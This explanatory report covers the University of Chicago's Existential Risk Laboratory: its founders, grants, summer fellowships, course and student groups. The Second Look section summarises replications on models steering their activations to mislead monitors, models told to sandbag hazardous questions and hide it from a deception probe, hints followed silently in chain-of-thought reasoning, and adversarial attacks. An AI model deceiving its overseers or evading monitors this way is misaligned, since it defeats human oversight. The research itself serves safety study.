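# The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab): its leaders, fellowships and direction

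## What is XLab, how did it begin, and who runs and funds it?

The Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, is a small group at the University of Chicago that studies and teaches about threats to civilization, including nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The astrophysicist Daniel Holz founded it in the early 2020s. It runs a ten-week summer research fellowship, supports student research during the rest of the year, offers an undergraduate course and organizes conferences, but it has no degree program of its own. It depends on grants, mostly from a handful of donors who also fund much other work on global catastrophes.

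An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization would not recover. Much of what XLab studies counts as existential risk only because the definition includes collapse. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, the paleontologist David Jablonski doubted that even a third world war would kill everyone: "As a biological species, we're hard to kill." In the fossil record, species with a broad geographic range tend to survive shocks, and people live everywhere from Antarctica to the high Himalayas. The atmospheric scientist Elisabeth Moyer said that two degrees of warming would not end the species either, though it would flood coastlines and make some places unfit for farming.

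Nuclear war qualifies mainly under the second half of the definition. The astrophysicist Robert Rosner explained in the same article that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and kill agriculture worldwide. The resulting famine could end civilization but leave survivors. Holz usually speaks of the end of civilization rather than extinction, which is a broader standard. XLab also includes climate change, though it is debatable whether two degrees of warming meets even that standard.

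According to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), XLab is one of a handful of academic centers that work on several existential risks together, while most focus on one, such as climate change or nuclear war. The best-known of the handful is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn started in 2012.

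XLab belongs to the University of Chicago's Physical Sciences Division, which also houses the physics, astronomy and mathematics departments. In an undated advertisement for an XLab project associate, the university called the lab an "initiative" of the division and listed the job under the Enrico Fermi Institute, a physics research institute to which Holz belongs. The university says the lab is meant to bring together scholars from different fields and support research groups in "existential risk studies", and also to work on outreach and undergraduate education.

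### A course and a fellowship

One of XLab's two origins was a course, *Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World*. Holz and the sociologist James Evans developed it before the COVID-19 pandemic and taught it online in spring 2021, when more than 75 undergraduates enrolled. University of Chicago Magazine later described the course as "a sort of proving ground" for a laboratory that Holz had in mind, which was "still in the planning stages". The laboratory would teach students about the risks covered in the course and how to reduce them, whatever careers they went on to.

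XLab also grew out of a summer fellowship that the university's effective altruism group presented on its website as the Chicago School of Existential Risk. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank existential risk among the most pressing problems. The early fellowship offered undergraduate and graduate students 12 weeks of full-time, in-person research on AI and biosecurity risks.

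Holz and Evans had built their course around nuclear war, climate change and, increasingly, disinformation, with AI and pandemics "waiting in the wings", as Holz put it. The fellowship started with AI and biology. XLab's present range seems to combine the subjects of the course and the fellowship.

In June 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $207,000 over 18 months for the fellowship, to be paid to the university rather than the student group. Holz also dates the summer program to 2022. In its next grant notice, for 2023, Open Philanthropy called the fellowship the Existential Risk Laboratory, "formerly known as the Chicago School of Existential Risk", but did not explain the change. It remains unclear how a program on an effective altruism group's website became part of an astrophysicist's laboratory.

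Sources conflict on when XLab began. The magazine article, which describes the lab as still being planned, must date from 2023. It mentions that the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close civilization is to destroying itself, had moved that year from 100 seconds to midnight to 90, and that NASA had crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid the previous fall. Yet Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program* gives an award date of May 2023 and already uses the XLab name. (Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money.) In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, described a laboratory that was already running courses and fellowships. Physics Today put the founding "a few years" after 2012. Taken literally,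 that would be well before the course, so it is probably loose phrasing.

The most likely explanation is that the name came before the institution. In 2024, Open Philanthropy still defined the Existential Risk Laboratory as only "a summer research fellowship", but Holz had something larger and more permanent in mind. In 2023 the fellowship existed and had the name, while Holz was still building the rest. If that is right, the fellowship dates from 2022 and the name from 2023, and no single date fits the laboratory as a whole.

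### Holz, Evans and the question of titles

Holz earned his master's degree and his 1998 doctorate at Chicago, where he is now a professor of physics and of astronomy and astrophysics. He studies general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and its implications for stars and the universe as a whole. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he belongs to the collaboration behind LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory. LIGO detects gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by violent events such as the collision of two black holes. Holz was part of the team that announced the first detection of these waves in early 2016. In 2017 he took part in the first "multi-messenger" observation of two merging neutron stars, in which astronomers detected both gravitational waves and light from the same event. He shared the 2016 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental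 Physics and received the university's Quantrell Award for undergraduate teaching in 2015.

Holz came to existential risk through the Bulletin, which University of Chicago scientists founded in 1945 and which sets the Doomsday Clock. It is independent of the university. Holz was co-chair of its Science and Security Board at the time of the 2023 magazine article and has since become chair. Lawfare's *Daniel Holz*, a contributor biography, lists that post together with "founding director of the Existential Risk Laboratory". He still seems to be the lab's director, although "founding director" can be an honorary title for someone who has moved on. In June 2026 he spoke for XLab and its plans in Physics Today, and the article named no other director.

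Evans came to the subject from a different background. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 2004 and studies how groups of people think and know things, including where ideas come from, how researchers reach agreement, and how certainty grows or fades. He directs the Knowledge Lab, which uses AI and very large data sets to study how people create knowledge and how they could do it better. Open Philanthropy also supports that lab, as do many others, including the US National Science Foundation and Meta.

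Evans taught XLab's founding course with Holz, but it is unconfirmed whether he is, or ever was, the lab's faculty director. A University of Hong Kong biography (2026) names him as director of the Knowledge Lab and of the Chicago Center for Computational Social Science. The center's own profile, *James Evans*, lists him as its faculty co-director and as faculty director of a master's program. The speaker's note for his talk *The case for alien AI* adds an Institute for Trusted Intelligence in Society. None of these lists of posts includes XLab. Short biographies leave things out, so the omission is only weak evidence that he never held the title, but there is no stronger evidence that he did.

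The same goes for the executive director. At an American university center, the faculty director is normally a professor who sets the intellectual direction, recruits colleagues to take part and represents the center to deans and donors, while also teaching and doing research. The executive director is normally a full-time staff member who manages budgets, hiring and programs. The division is not strict. When the University of Chicago advertised for an executive director of another of its centers, the Bike Shop, which applies AI to social problems, it wanted a strategic leader who "combines vision with hands-on execution".

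Someone at XLab must do this kind of work, but the job advertisement for the project associate gives no names and doesn't mention an executive director. It refers only to "XLab leadership", a financial administrator and the operations leads of individual programs. Cambridge's center has been more explicit. The membership list in the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* includes an executive director, a deputy director, an academic program manager and about a dozen researchers. Holz is the only XLab leader whose title is confirmed by outside sources.

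### The grants

Open Philanthropy has been XLab's most regular donor, with grants every year from 2022 to 2025. The grants from 2022 to 2024 went to the university for the summer fellowship. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* lists two grants totaling $380,800, with $244,728 going to the university and $136,072 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university research groups.

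In *The University of Chicago* (2023), the Future of Life Institute recommended the other large early grant, $380,000 for a postdoctoral fellowship and undergraduate courses as well as the summer program. It described these as steps toward a minor (a secondary subject within a bachelor's degree) in existential risk studies. The minor would have to be offered by "an entity with active faculty research groups", which XLab evidently was not yet in 2023.

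For 2026, the money came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors on grants. The fund recommended $310,000 from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn, the Skype cofounder who helped start the Cambridge center.

| Year | Source | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $207,000 over 18 months | University of Chicago | Chicago School of Existential Risk, a student research fellowship |
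| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000 | University of Chicago | The same fellowship, under the XLab name |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $380,000 | University of Chicago | Postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses, summer fellowship |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $301,800 | University of Chicago | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | Good Ventures | $380,800 | University of Chicago ($244,728) and Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Summer fellowship, with projects "in AI and other existential risk areas" |
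| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $329,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | General support |

These recommendations total about $1.88 million over five years. Donors normally follow them but don't have to. XLab may also have income from the university or private gifts that no funder has published.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) also lists $380,000 for XLab. This is almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's grant listed a second time, since the amount and year match and the round's donors were Tallinn and the institute, so the table includes it only once.

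The announcement explains how XLab won the money. Six recommenders each put a value on giving more to each applicant. An algorithm then had them take turns allocating funds, after which they discussed the result and revised their numbers. The donors decided how much weight each recommender should have and could adjust the final amounts. The fund says this method favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. The $380,000 therefore shows that at least one recommender strongly supported XLab, but not that all six did.

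XLab's funding is more concentrated than the number of names in the table suggests. Good Ventures lists the 2023 and 2025 Open Philanthropy grants as its own. It probably also paid for the 2022 and 2024 grants, in which case nearly four-fifths of the total came from Moskovitz and Tuna. XLab could lose most of its known budget if the couple decided to stop funding it.

These donors mainly want to bring more capable people into the field, and research results are secondary. Good Ventures filed the 2023 grant under "growing and empowering the EA community", where EA means effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's version of the same notice instead refers to "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". By 2024 the heading was "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The 2025 grant had a narrower aim, as it came out of a request for work that builds capacity to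 deal with "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Until 2024 all of the money went to the university. In 2025 a little over a third went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and in 2026 all of the published money did. According to Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley group gives its university partners support "that would be difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Neither donor explained the change in XLab's funding, but simpler procedures would obviously help a small program that has to house and pay new fellows every summer.

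Because XLab depends on grants, none of its staff jobs are permanent. The university told applicants for the project associate post that XLab's grants would pay for it and that it should continue "as long as funding allows". The pay was $33 to $40 an hour for a 37.5-hour week, or roughly $64,000 to $78,000 a year. Before benefits, this junior position would take a fifth to a quarter of the 2026 grants. General support, which XLab can spend on whatever it needs, suits such salaries better than money for a single summer program, but it also runs out. The associate's duties include tracking spending against grants, looking for new funding and helping to write proposals.

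## How do XLab's fellowships work, and what have they produced?

XLab ran two fellowships in the summer of 2026. In the older one, the Summer Research Fellowship, students and early-career researchers spend ten weeks in Chicago researching their own questions. In the new one, Second Look, fellows repeat published AI safety experiments to check the results. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, through misuse or their own behavior.

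### From application to final paper

XLab accepted applications for the 2026 Summer Research Fellowship until March 15 and asked applicants to spend no more than three hours on them. Applicants needed permission to work in the United States because XLab cannot sponsor visas. This mostly limits the program to citizens, permanent residents and international students already at American universities.

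XLab wanted people who were committed to a career in AI safety or nuclear security and knew the field's open questions, but had not yet had the chance to lead a substantial project. Only those planning a technical project needed a technical background, and XLab expected them to have completed ARENA (a training course in the engineering side of AI safety research) or something similar.

A large part of each fellow's work is choosing a research question and arguing that it matters. Fellows also pick their own methods. XLab presents this as practice for running a research program rather than assisting with someone else's. With help from the staff, fellows also have to identify someone who knows the subject well and ask that person to be their mentor. Fellows still decide where the project goes. A research manager meets each fellow one-on-one throughout the summer, so someone follows the project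 closely even if the mentor is busy or far away.

The program includes workshops on forecasting, general research skills and open-source intelligence (drawing conclusions from publicly available information). Fellows review one another's work and question visiting researchers and policy practitioners. By the end, they must deliver a journal article, workshop submission, white paper or equivalent. Some may then continue with XLab as affiliate researchers.

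The 2026 program ran from June 15 to August 22, with places for 15 to 20 fellows. Each received $10,000, a dormitory room and meals. Technical fellows also got $4,000 for computing and access to commercial AI models. The stipends cost $150,000 to $200,000, or 46 to 61 percent of the $329,000 in grants that donors have published for 2026. The technical allowance would add $60,000 to $80,000 if every fellow had a technical project. These figures exclude room and board.

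### How the program has changed

In 2023, XLab shortened its summer fellowship to ten weeks, from 12 under the Chicago School of Existential Risk, and opened it to climate change and nuclear safety, but reserved at least half of the projects for AI (*Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*). In 2024 it added "risk multipliers", problems that worsen other dangers, such as climate-induced migration and weak infrastructure. JoNeedsSleep's *Call for Applications* (2025) and a University of Chicago notice to graduate students announced the same subjects for the following summer.

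| Year | Length | Stipend | Planned cohort | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (probably) | 12 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | AI and biosecurity |
| 2023 | 10 weeks | $7,000 with room and board, or $9,600 without | 10–20 | AI, biosecurity, extreme climate change and nuclear safety |
| 2024 | 10 weeks | $7,500, with optional free room and board | Unknown | AI, natural and engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and risk multipliers |
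| 2025 | 10 weeks | $7,500 with room and board, or $9,500 without | 10–20 | Same as 2024 |
| 2026 | 10 weeks | $10,000 with room and board, plus $4,000 in computing for technical fellows | 15–20 | AI safety and security, nuclear security, and where they meet |

XLab narrowed its focus in 2026, dropping pandemics and most climate work. A study of nuclear winter would still fit, since XLab lists nuclear winter among the neglected questions in nuclear security.

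XLab also began looking for a different kind of applicant. In 2023 it welcomed students with no previous exposure to existential risk and promised that staff and mentors would help them find a topic. In 2024 it still invited people of "any experience level" to test whether research suited them, and accepted literature reviews from less experienced fellows. The 2026 program was for people who had mostly decided already that research suited them. Its stipend was a third higher than the 2025 stipend for fellows living on campus.

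### What is known about the summer fellows' results

Holz told Physics Today in June 2026 that more than 100 students had taken part in the summer program since 2022. That averages more than 20 a year even over five summers, which is above the top of every range in the table. Either some cohorts were larger than planned or Holz was also counting other participants, such as the Second Look fellows.

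Fellows have studied ways to deter an Iran capable of building nuclear weapons, the climate effects of nuclear winter, and wastewater monitoring to detect signs of a pandemic. They have also studied deception and situational awareness in AI agents. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests.

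It is unconfirmed which of these projects became published papers, what their results were, and what the fellows went on to do. The lack of career information is an important gap because the donors' aim is to bring capable people into the field, so a summer that produced no notable paper could still be a success if several fellows went on to useful jobs.

The available testimonials contain little evidence about either outcome. XLab published six from the 2023 cohort while recruiting for 2024, and presumably chose favorable ones. They still show that fellows mainly valued each other. Several wrote that they had learned most from conversations within the cohort, and one had previously known almost nobody else interested in existential risk. Another had expected to write a report on AI governance but carried out a technical project instead.

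Even good career data would be hard to interpret, because people who win a competitive AI safety fellowship are likely to end up working in the field anyway. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants whom XLab narrowly rejected, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Second Look

Second Look has a clearer public record. A University of Chicago mailing-list page, *XLab Second Look Operations*, identifies it as a program of the lab. Second Look's founder, Zephaniah Roe, says its fellows replicate "load-bearing AI safety papers", meaning papers that other research or policy relies on.

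The idea began in *zroe1's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, where Roe wrote that several well-received safety papers were proving hard to replicate. Roe called one "mostly false" and said its good statistics came from a very specific evaluation setup. Roe, who had not yet graduated, thought a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. One reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organization that did this. Another offered $500 for a single replication, half of it only if the original result failed to replicate.

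Such a bounty would reward people for finding failures, which is close to what Roe later warned against. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, Roe compared looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, where investigators will come back with convincing stories whether or not ghosts exist. Roe now thought that influential papers were rarely just wrong but often left out part of the story, and expected most replications to find that "everything works", with at most a couple of minor issues.

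Second Look's replicators rebuild each experiment from scratch, following the paper exactly, to see whether they get the same results. They don't rerun the original code because that would repeat any mistakes in it. They then look for weaknesses, such as an effect that fails a statistical test, appears in only one family of models, or depends on a poor baseline. If they can't reproduce a result, they contact the original researchers, since the replication may itself be wrong. If the two sides can't agree, Second Look plans to publish the researchers' comments with its own findings.

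Roe set out five criteria for choosing papers:

- how much the paper shapes public discussion, policy or company practice
- how much other research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail
- how much time and money the replication would take
- how recent it is

Some readers doubted that the field needed such a group. One argued that AI companies already test safety techniques before adopting them. Roe doubted that this happens much and said that outsiders cannot learn from unpublished tests. Another asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers substantial effort. Roe cited a paper on adversarial training from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, but its authors had themselves acknowledged that parts of the write-up were misleading. The example shows that flawed claims get published, but not that the field needs outsiders to correct them. Roe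 argued more convincingly that a flaw wastes less effort if someone finds it before others build on the result.

Roe supervised the 2026 replications with Yixiong Hao. Three of them show what the fellows did.

### Can a model control its internal states?

One way to monitor an AI system is to read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This method would be much less useful if a model could alter its activations to mislead the monitor. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reported that the company's Claude models had some control over their activations, though introspective abilities in general were still "highly unreliable".

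In the test, researchers ask a model to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. To find out how the model represents the word, they ask it to talk about the word, record its activations, and subtract the average activations for other words. The result is a "concept vector". They then measure how closely the activations during the writing task align with that vector. Lindsey found a closer match when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to.

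*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, the Second Look replication, extended the test to 14 openly available models from three families, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The replicators used Lindsey's 50 words and 50 sentences but compared the match with the range of matches for unrelated words, a stricter baseline than Lindsey's, which was zero. All 14 models showed the effect.

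Lindsey had found a larger gap between the two instructions in less capable Claude models. The replication found no clear trend with size, though it had too few models per family to rule one out. Even the smallest models showed the effect, so the replicators doubted that it involved anything like a model reflecting on its own thoughts. They suspected a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain words as worth attention. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it directly.

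They also tested whether a model could use this control to escape detection. They told two Qwen models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects and hide that they were doing so. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, looked for signs of deception. Some prompts also mentioned the probe or told the model to suppress the signal. The models still gave wrong answers on purpose 88 to 96 percent of the time, and the probe worked about as well as before. This is reassuring only about models told to evade the probe, as a model trained to fool it might do better.

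A separate replication, *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, found the same basic effect in one model, but weaker than in Claude.

### Why do small changes fool neural networks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traced some of this weakness to the way networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. The features then overlap, so an attacker can affect one by changing another.

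The Second Look fellows rebuilt the paper's toy classifier and reproduced the three main claims about it. Standard attacks moved inputs in almost exactly the direction the theory predicts. Attacks also transferred better between separately trained networks when correlations in the data had led the networks to arrange their features similarly. Robustness fell as the network had to represent more features per dimension. The table gives the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

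| Features per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Second Look, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Second Look, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The trend is the same in every column, but some of the numbers differ a lot. With two dimensions, the fellows' network was more robust, which they attribute to training it for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. With five dimensions, it was mostly less robust because they used a stronger attack, which the paper described but the researchers' released code did not include. Anyone who only reran the code would probably have missed the discrepancy. It doesn't overturn the paper's conclusion, and it is about as big a problem as Roe had predicted.

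### Does written reasoning reveal what a model is doing?

Many current models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of bad behavior, but it doesn't always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google had tested this by adding hints at a wrong answer to difficult multiple-choice questions. Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed hints that required a calculation, and when they did, the calculation appeared in their written reasoning. This suggests that monitoring may work best on hard tasks, which are probably also the more dangerous ones.

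The Second Look fellow Arav Dhoot wanted to know whether this was true only of Gemini. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, he tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, he used 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint. This made it easier to tell a model that had followed the hint from one that didn't know the answer.

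The main result held. Every model's rate of following simple hints without mentioning them in its reasoning was 3 to 38 percentage points above what chance would explain. For hints that required calculation, the excess was at most about 5 points. Dhoot also found that the models most easily swayed by a hint were not the ones most likely to leave it out of their reasoning. A developer who measured only how easily hints sway a model could therefore misjudge how well monitoring would work.

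Dhoot was cautious about the safety implications because the experiment cannot show whether a model ignores a complicated hint because it cannot work it out or because it is less inclined to use it. He also found that the tasks requiring written reasoning vary by model. Most of the models needed it for multi-digit multiplication, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. A safety argument based on monitoring therefore has to be made separately for each model.

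That is a practical problem when companies release new models every few weeks. Second Look planned a trial for fall 2026 in which a part-time undergraduate would rerun its completed replications on new models, for up to about $5,000 per paper. The code already exists, so adding a model takes little work. The harder part is that new models' training data may include descriptions of the experiments, so the models may recognize them and behave differently.

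### Can newcomers reach the frontier in months?

XLab justifies relying on junior researchers by arguing that AI safety is a young field whose researchers have not agreed on its basic problems. It thinks they have probably overlooked important questions, and that the literature is small enough for a dedicated newcomer to reach the frontier within months. XLab thinks this is even more true of the overlap between AI and nuclear security, because very few people know both subjects.

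The replications support part of this claim, because they show the fellows understand current research. In one summer, fellows rebuilt recent experiments, extended two to many more models, and found a mismatch between a paper and its code. Dhoot's distinction between following a hint and failing to mention it is a useful addition to the original work.

However, a replication starts from a question someone else has already shown to be worth asking. Summer Research Fellows have to find such a question themselves, which is arguably the hardest part of research, and there is much less evidence of how well they do it. The lack of agreement about basic problems leaves room for newcomers, but it also makes it harder for them, and for XLab, to tell an overlooked question from an unimportant one.

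It is also unclear how much experience these newcomers already had. Second Look's fellows may have had years of relevant experience, and the 2026 Summer Research Fellowship favored people who already knew the field. The 2023 cohort, which was open to complete beginners, would be a better test of XLab's claim.

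## What does XLab teach, and what do its students do during the year?

XLab's 2026 fellowships were mostly for people who already knew the field. Newcomers can start with Holz and Evans's course, *Are We Doomed?* During the year, students can also study AI security online, join an AI safety group or work on a research project. XLab hopes to build a degree program eventually, but so far it offers no qualification in existential risk.

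### How the course works

The class meets once a week for almost three hours. A guest expert lectures on a different subject each time and takes questions. Students prepare with articles, films and novels, which in 2021 included Stanley Kubrick's nuclear satire *Dr. Strangelove* and Albert Camus's *The Plague*, according to University of Chicago Magazine. The course is part of Big Problems, a university program on matters of global concern, and is also listed under astronomy and sociology. The 2024 class included both undergraduates and graduate students, according to a New Yorker passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Students tackle grim future scenarios in Are We Doomed class* (2024).

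Holz told the magazine that he and Evans mainly wanted students to know that existential threats exist and to stop taking civilization for granted. They were not trying to cover every way civilization could end. In a university press release on Newswise, he said they had not come in "with an agenda" and that everyone would "wrestle with it together".

The latest run with a known syllabus was in winter 2024, when Holz and Evans again taught the course together. It had nine sessions.

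| Date | Subject | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The Doomsday Clock and nuclear annihilation | Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| January 11 | Revolt of the machines | Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist |
| January 18 | Uncertainty and apocalypse | David Wallace-Wells, climate journalist |
| January 25 | Environmental devastation | David Archer, University of Chicago climate scientist |
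| February 1 | Misinformation and conflict | Carl Bergstrom, University of Washington biologist |
| February 8 | Utopia and dystopia | Jacqueline Feke, University of Waterloo philosopher |
| February 15 | Policy responses and government action | Jerry Brown, former governor of California |
| February 22 | Pandemics and other biological threats | Asha George, Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |
| February 29 | The future of existential threats | Martin Rees, cofounder of Cambridge's center |

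The undated UChicago News article *Are We Doomed class debates end world and finds reason hope* covers a winter run of the class. It calls Holz XLab's "director" rather than "founding director" and mentions no XLab position for Evans.

### A week on nuclear war and a week on AI

For the nuclear week in 2024, students read the latest Doomsday Clock statement and watched an introductory video on how nuclear weapons spread. They also read an article on how a nuclear war would kill almost everyone and another on a US commission's call for a larger arsenal. An article on the probability of nuclear war was optional. The suggested films included *Fail Safe* and *The Day After*. Bronson had also been the first guest in 2021, and two articles from that year's syllabus remained as optional reading.

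The AI week covered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Students read a paper on managing AI risks that Hinton wrote with Yoshua Bengio, another prominent computer scientist, and others, along with its policy recommendations. They also read an overview of possible AI catastrophes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Anyone who needed the basics could watch an hour-long introduction to language models. The films included *2001*, *Her* and *The Terminator*.

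These AI readings were rather one-sided. None of them seems to argue that the danger from AI is exaggerated, and Russell's article is a reply to experts who say it is. The environmental readings were more varied, and included the introduction to Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World* as well as much gloomier work. Students may have heard the skeptical case about AI in discussion.

Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, lectured over Zoom to several dozen students, most of them born in this century. Rivka Galchen described him in The New Yorker as cheerful and apparently certain that things would soon go terribly wrong. The students laughed when Hinton, then 76, told them he had "timed" his life perfectly, because he was born just after the Second World War and would "die before the end".

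AI seems to have become more prominent in the course. In 2021 Holz did not count it among the "headline threats", but in 2024 the second week covered AI, with one of the world's best-known AI researchers as the guest. That was still only one session in nine. The opening week covered nuclear war, as did much of the reading for Brown's session, which also dealt with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A panel and a screening of *Oppenheimer* followed the last class.

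The next class may read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a more extreme account of the danger from AI. In the 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. When Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked Holz in early 2026 whether he could assign it, Holz said it would probably be on the list for the "next iteration". Whether the course ran in 2025 or 2026 is unconfirmed, though Physics Today listed it among XLab's current offerings in June 2026.

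### How students respond

Holz told University of Chicago Magazine that one of the big challenges is "to inform people without leaving them despondent". The 2021 final project was one way of dealing with this. Working alone or in groups, students had to make "one modest object that belongs to this future world". One project was a "recipe" for clean water.

The magazine took the projects as a sign that many students finished the course hopeful. The projects are weak evidence of that, because the assignment requires students to imagine a world where someone is still around to use the object, so a student who expected the worst could have made the same recipe.

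The 2024 syllabus also included a week on utopias and dystopias, for which students read Plato and E. M. Forster, and another on what governments can do. The readings included pieces by the writer Julian Brave NoiseCat on how Indigenous peoples have faced their own apocalypses.

Galchen watched the class for a whole term, according to The New Yorker's podcast episode *What Do We Know About How the World Might End?* (2024), in which she discussed how to understand the young people who may inherit such a future. In her account of the Hinton lecture, students could laugh about the subject, but people also laugh when they are frightened. UChicago News reported in a headline that the class found reason for hope, but a university's news office has an obvious interest in saying so. A survey of students before and after the course would be more informative, but XLab does not appear to have published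 one.

Holz's experience suggests that some students mainly want something to do. He told Shapira that students had come to him wanting to learn about existential risk and "make a difference", but he had nothing to offer them. The Bulletin could not help much because it is not a research unit. He founded XLab partly for such students.

### An online course in AI security

Holz also told Shapira that XLab's website has an "AI safety primer course" for students who want to contribute to the field. He probably meant the XLab AI Security Guide, a free online course, but this is unconfirmed. The guide is narrower than a general AI safety primer. It covers attacks specific to AI systems and defenses against them, but not ordinary computer security, such as protecting a model from theft.

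According to *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide*, XLab made the guide for students and early-career researchers. A lack of technical skills had held back some summer fellows, and XLab had turned down other applicants who couldn't show the necessary background. Existing courses such as ARENA taught other kinds of safety research but offered little on security.

Each page of the guide explains a research paper in plain language, and many pages have a coding exercise in which students reproduce a small version of the paper's main result. The guide launched with four sections and a fifth on the way. After an introduction, it covers older work on image-recognition systems, then language models, then models that anyone can download and modify. Students need to know some machine learning first. The sections get progressively harder, and students can take them in order or look up a single topic.

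The papers XLab chose for the guide either bear on existential risk or teach something that later work depends on. XLab is thinking mostly of misuse, such as someone using an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Students who finish the guide should have much of the technical grounding they need for XLab's own summer fellowship, a professor's research group or MATS, a program that pairs junior AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The guide can therefore bring people with some programming experience to the level XLab now expects of technical fellows, though it doesn't give them practice in choosing a research question.

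### The student AI safety group

Jo Jiao, a mathematics and philosophy student, helped start an undergraduate AI safety group at XLab. Physics Today reported that the group hosts speakers, runs groups on AI strategy and research, and offers an introductory fellowship. Unlike XLab's summer fellowships, this one is for learning about the field, including technical safety research, AI governance and AI security.

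Jiao told the magazine that the two main dangers are people using AI to do harm and a superintelligent system conspiring against humans. She wants the group to interest students in these problems and help them plan related careers, since universities are the start of the "talent pipeline". XLab's donors have much the same aim.

Chicago had an AI safety group before XLab was well established. In *Salad days*, Roe, the founder of Second Look, recalls six or seven students gathering in 2022 after a dinner held by the university's effective altruism group. They had no funding or mentors and could not book rooms, so they met in a dormitory's stairwells, where they could write on the concrete walls in chalk. It's unclear whether Jiao's group grew out of this one.

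Roe thinks something has been lost since 2022, when there was little reason to join except concern about humanity's survival. Student groups elsewhere may now have offices and budgets of more than $10,000 a year. Roe doesn't say this is bad, but argues that money and prestige make it harder to select for people who will make sacrifices. The same concern applies to XLab, which raised its summer stipend in 2026. But unpaid work also selects for people who can afford to do it.

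Jiao says she became a MATS fellow and spent the summer of 2026 interning at Redwood Research, the AI safety organization. But the founder of a group is likely to be unusually committed, so her career is weak evidence of what happens to ordinary members.

She also did research with Evans at the Knowledge Lab, not XLab. Jiao, Austin Kozlowski and Evans wrote a 2025 workshop paper on how training a language model with rewards on a narrow task can change its behavior more broadly. This matters for safety because developers need to know what else a model learns when they train it to do one thing. Students interested in AI safety can also find research opportunities at Chicago outside XLab.

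### Research during the year

In early 2026, Holz told Shapira about several of XLab's year-round student projects. In one, a working group was trying to improve models of nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from a nuclear war could cause.

Another project used AI tools to map the data centers where companies train and run AI systems. Holz pointed out that the resulting database could be thought of as "a target list" for a country that feared a rival was about to build superintelligence. If companies put small nuclear reactors beside data centers to power them, the reactors could become targets as well.

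The project involves AI, energy and war, which shows why Holz likes to study risks together. A public map would help researchers and governments, but it could also help an attacker. Holz did not say how XLab would handle this.

Other students were already trying to reproduce AI safety results, work that appears to be the start of Second Look.

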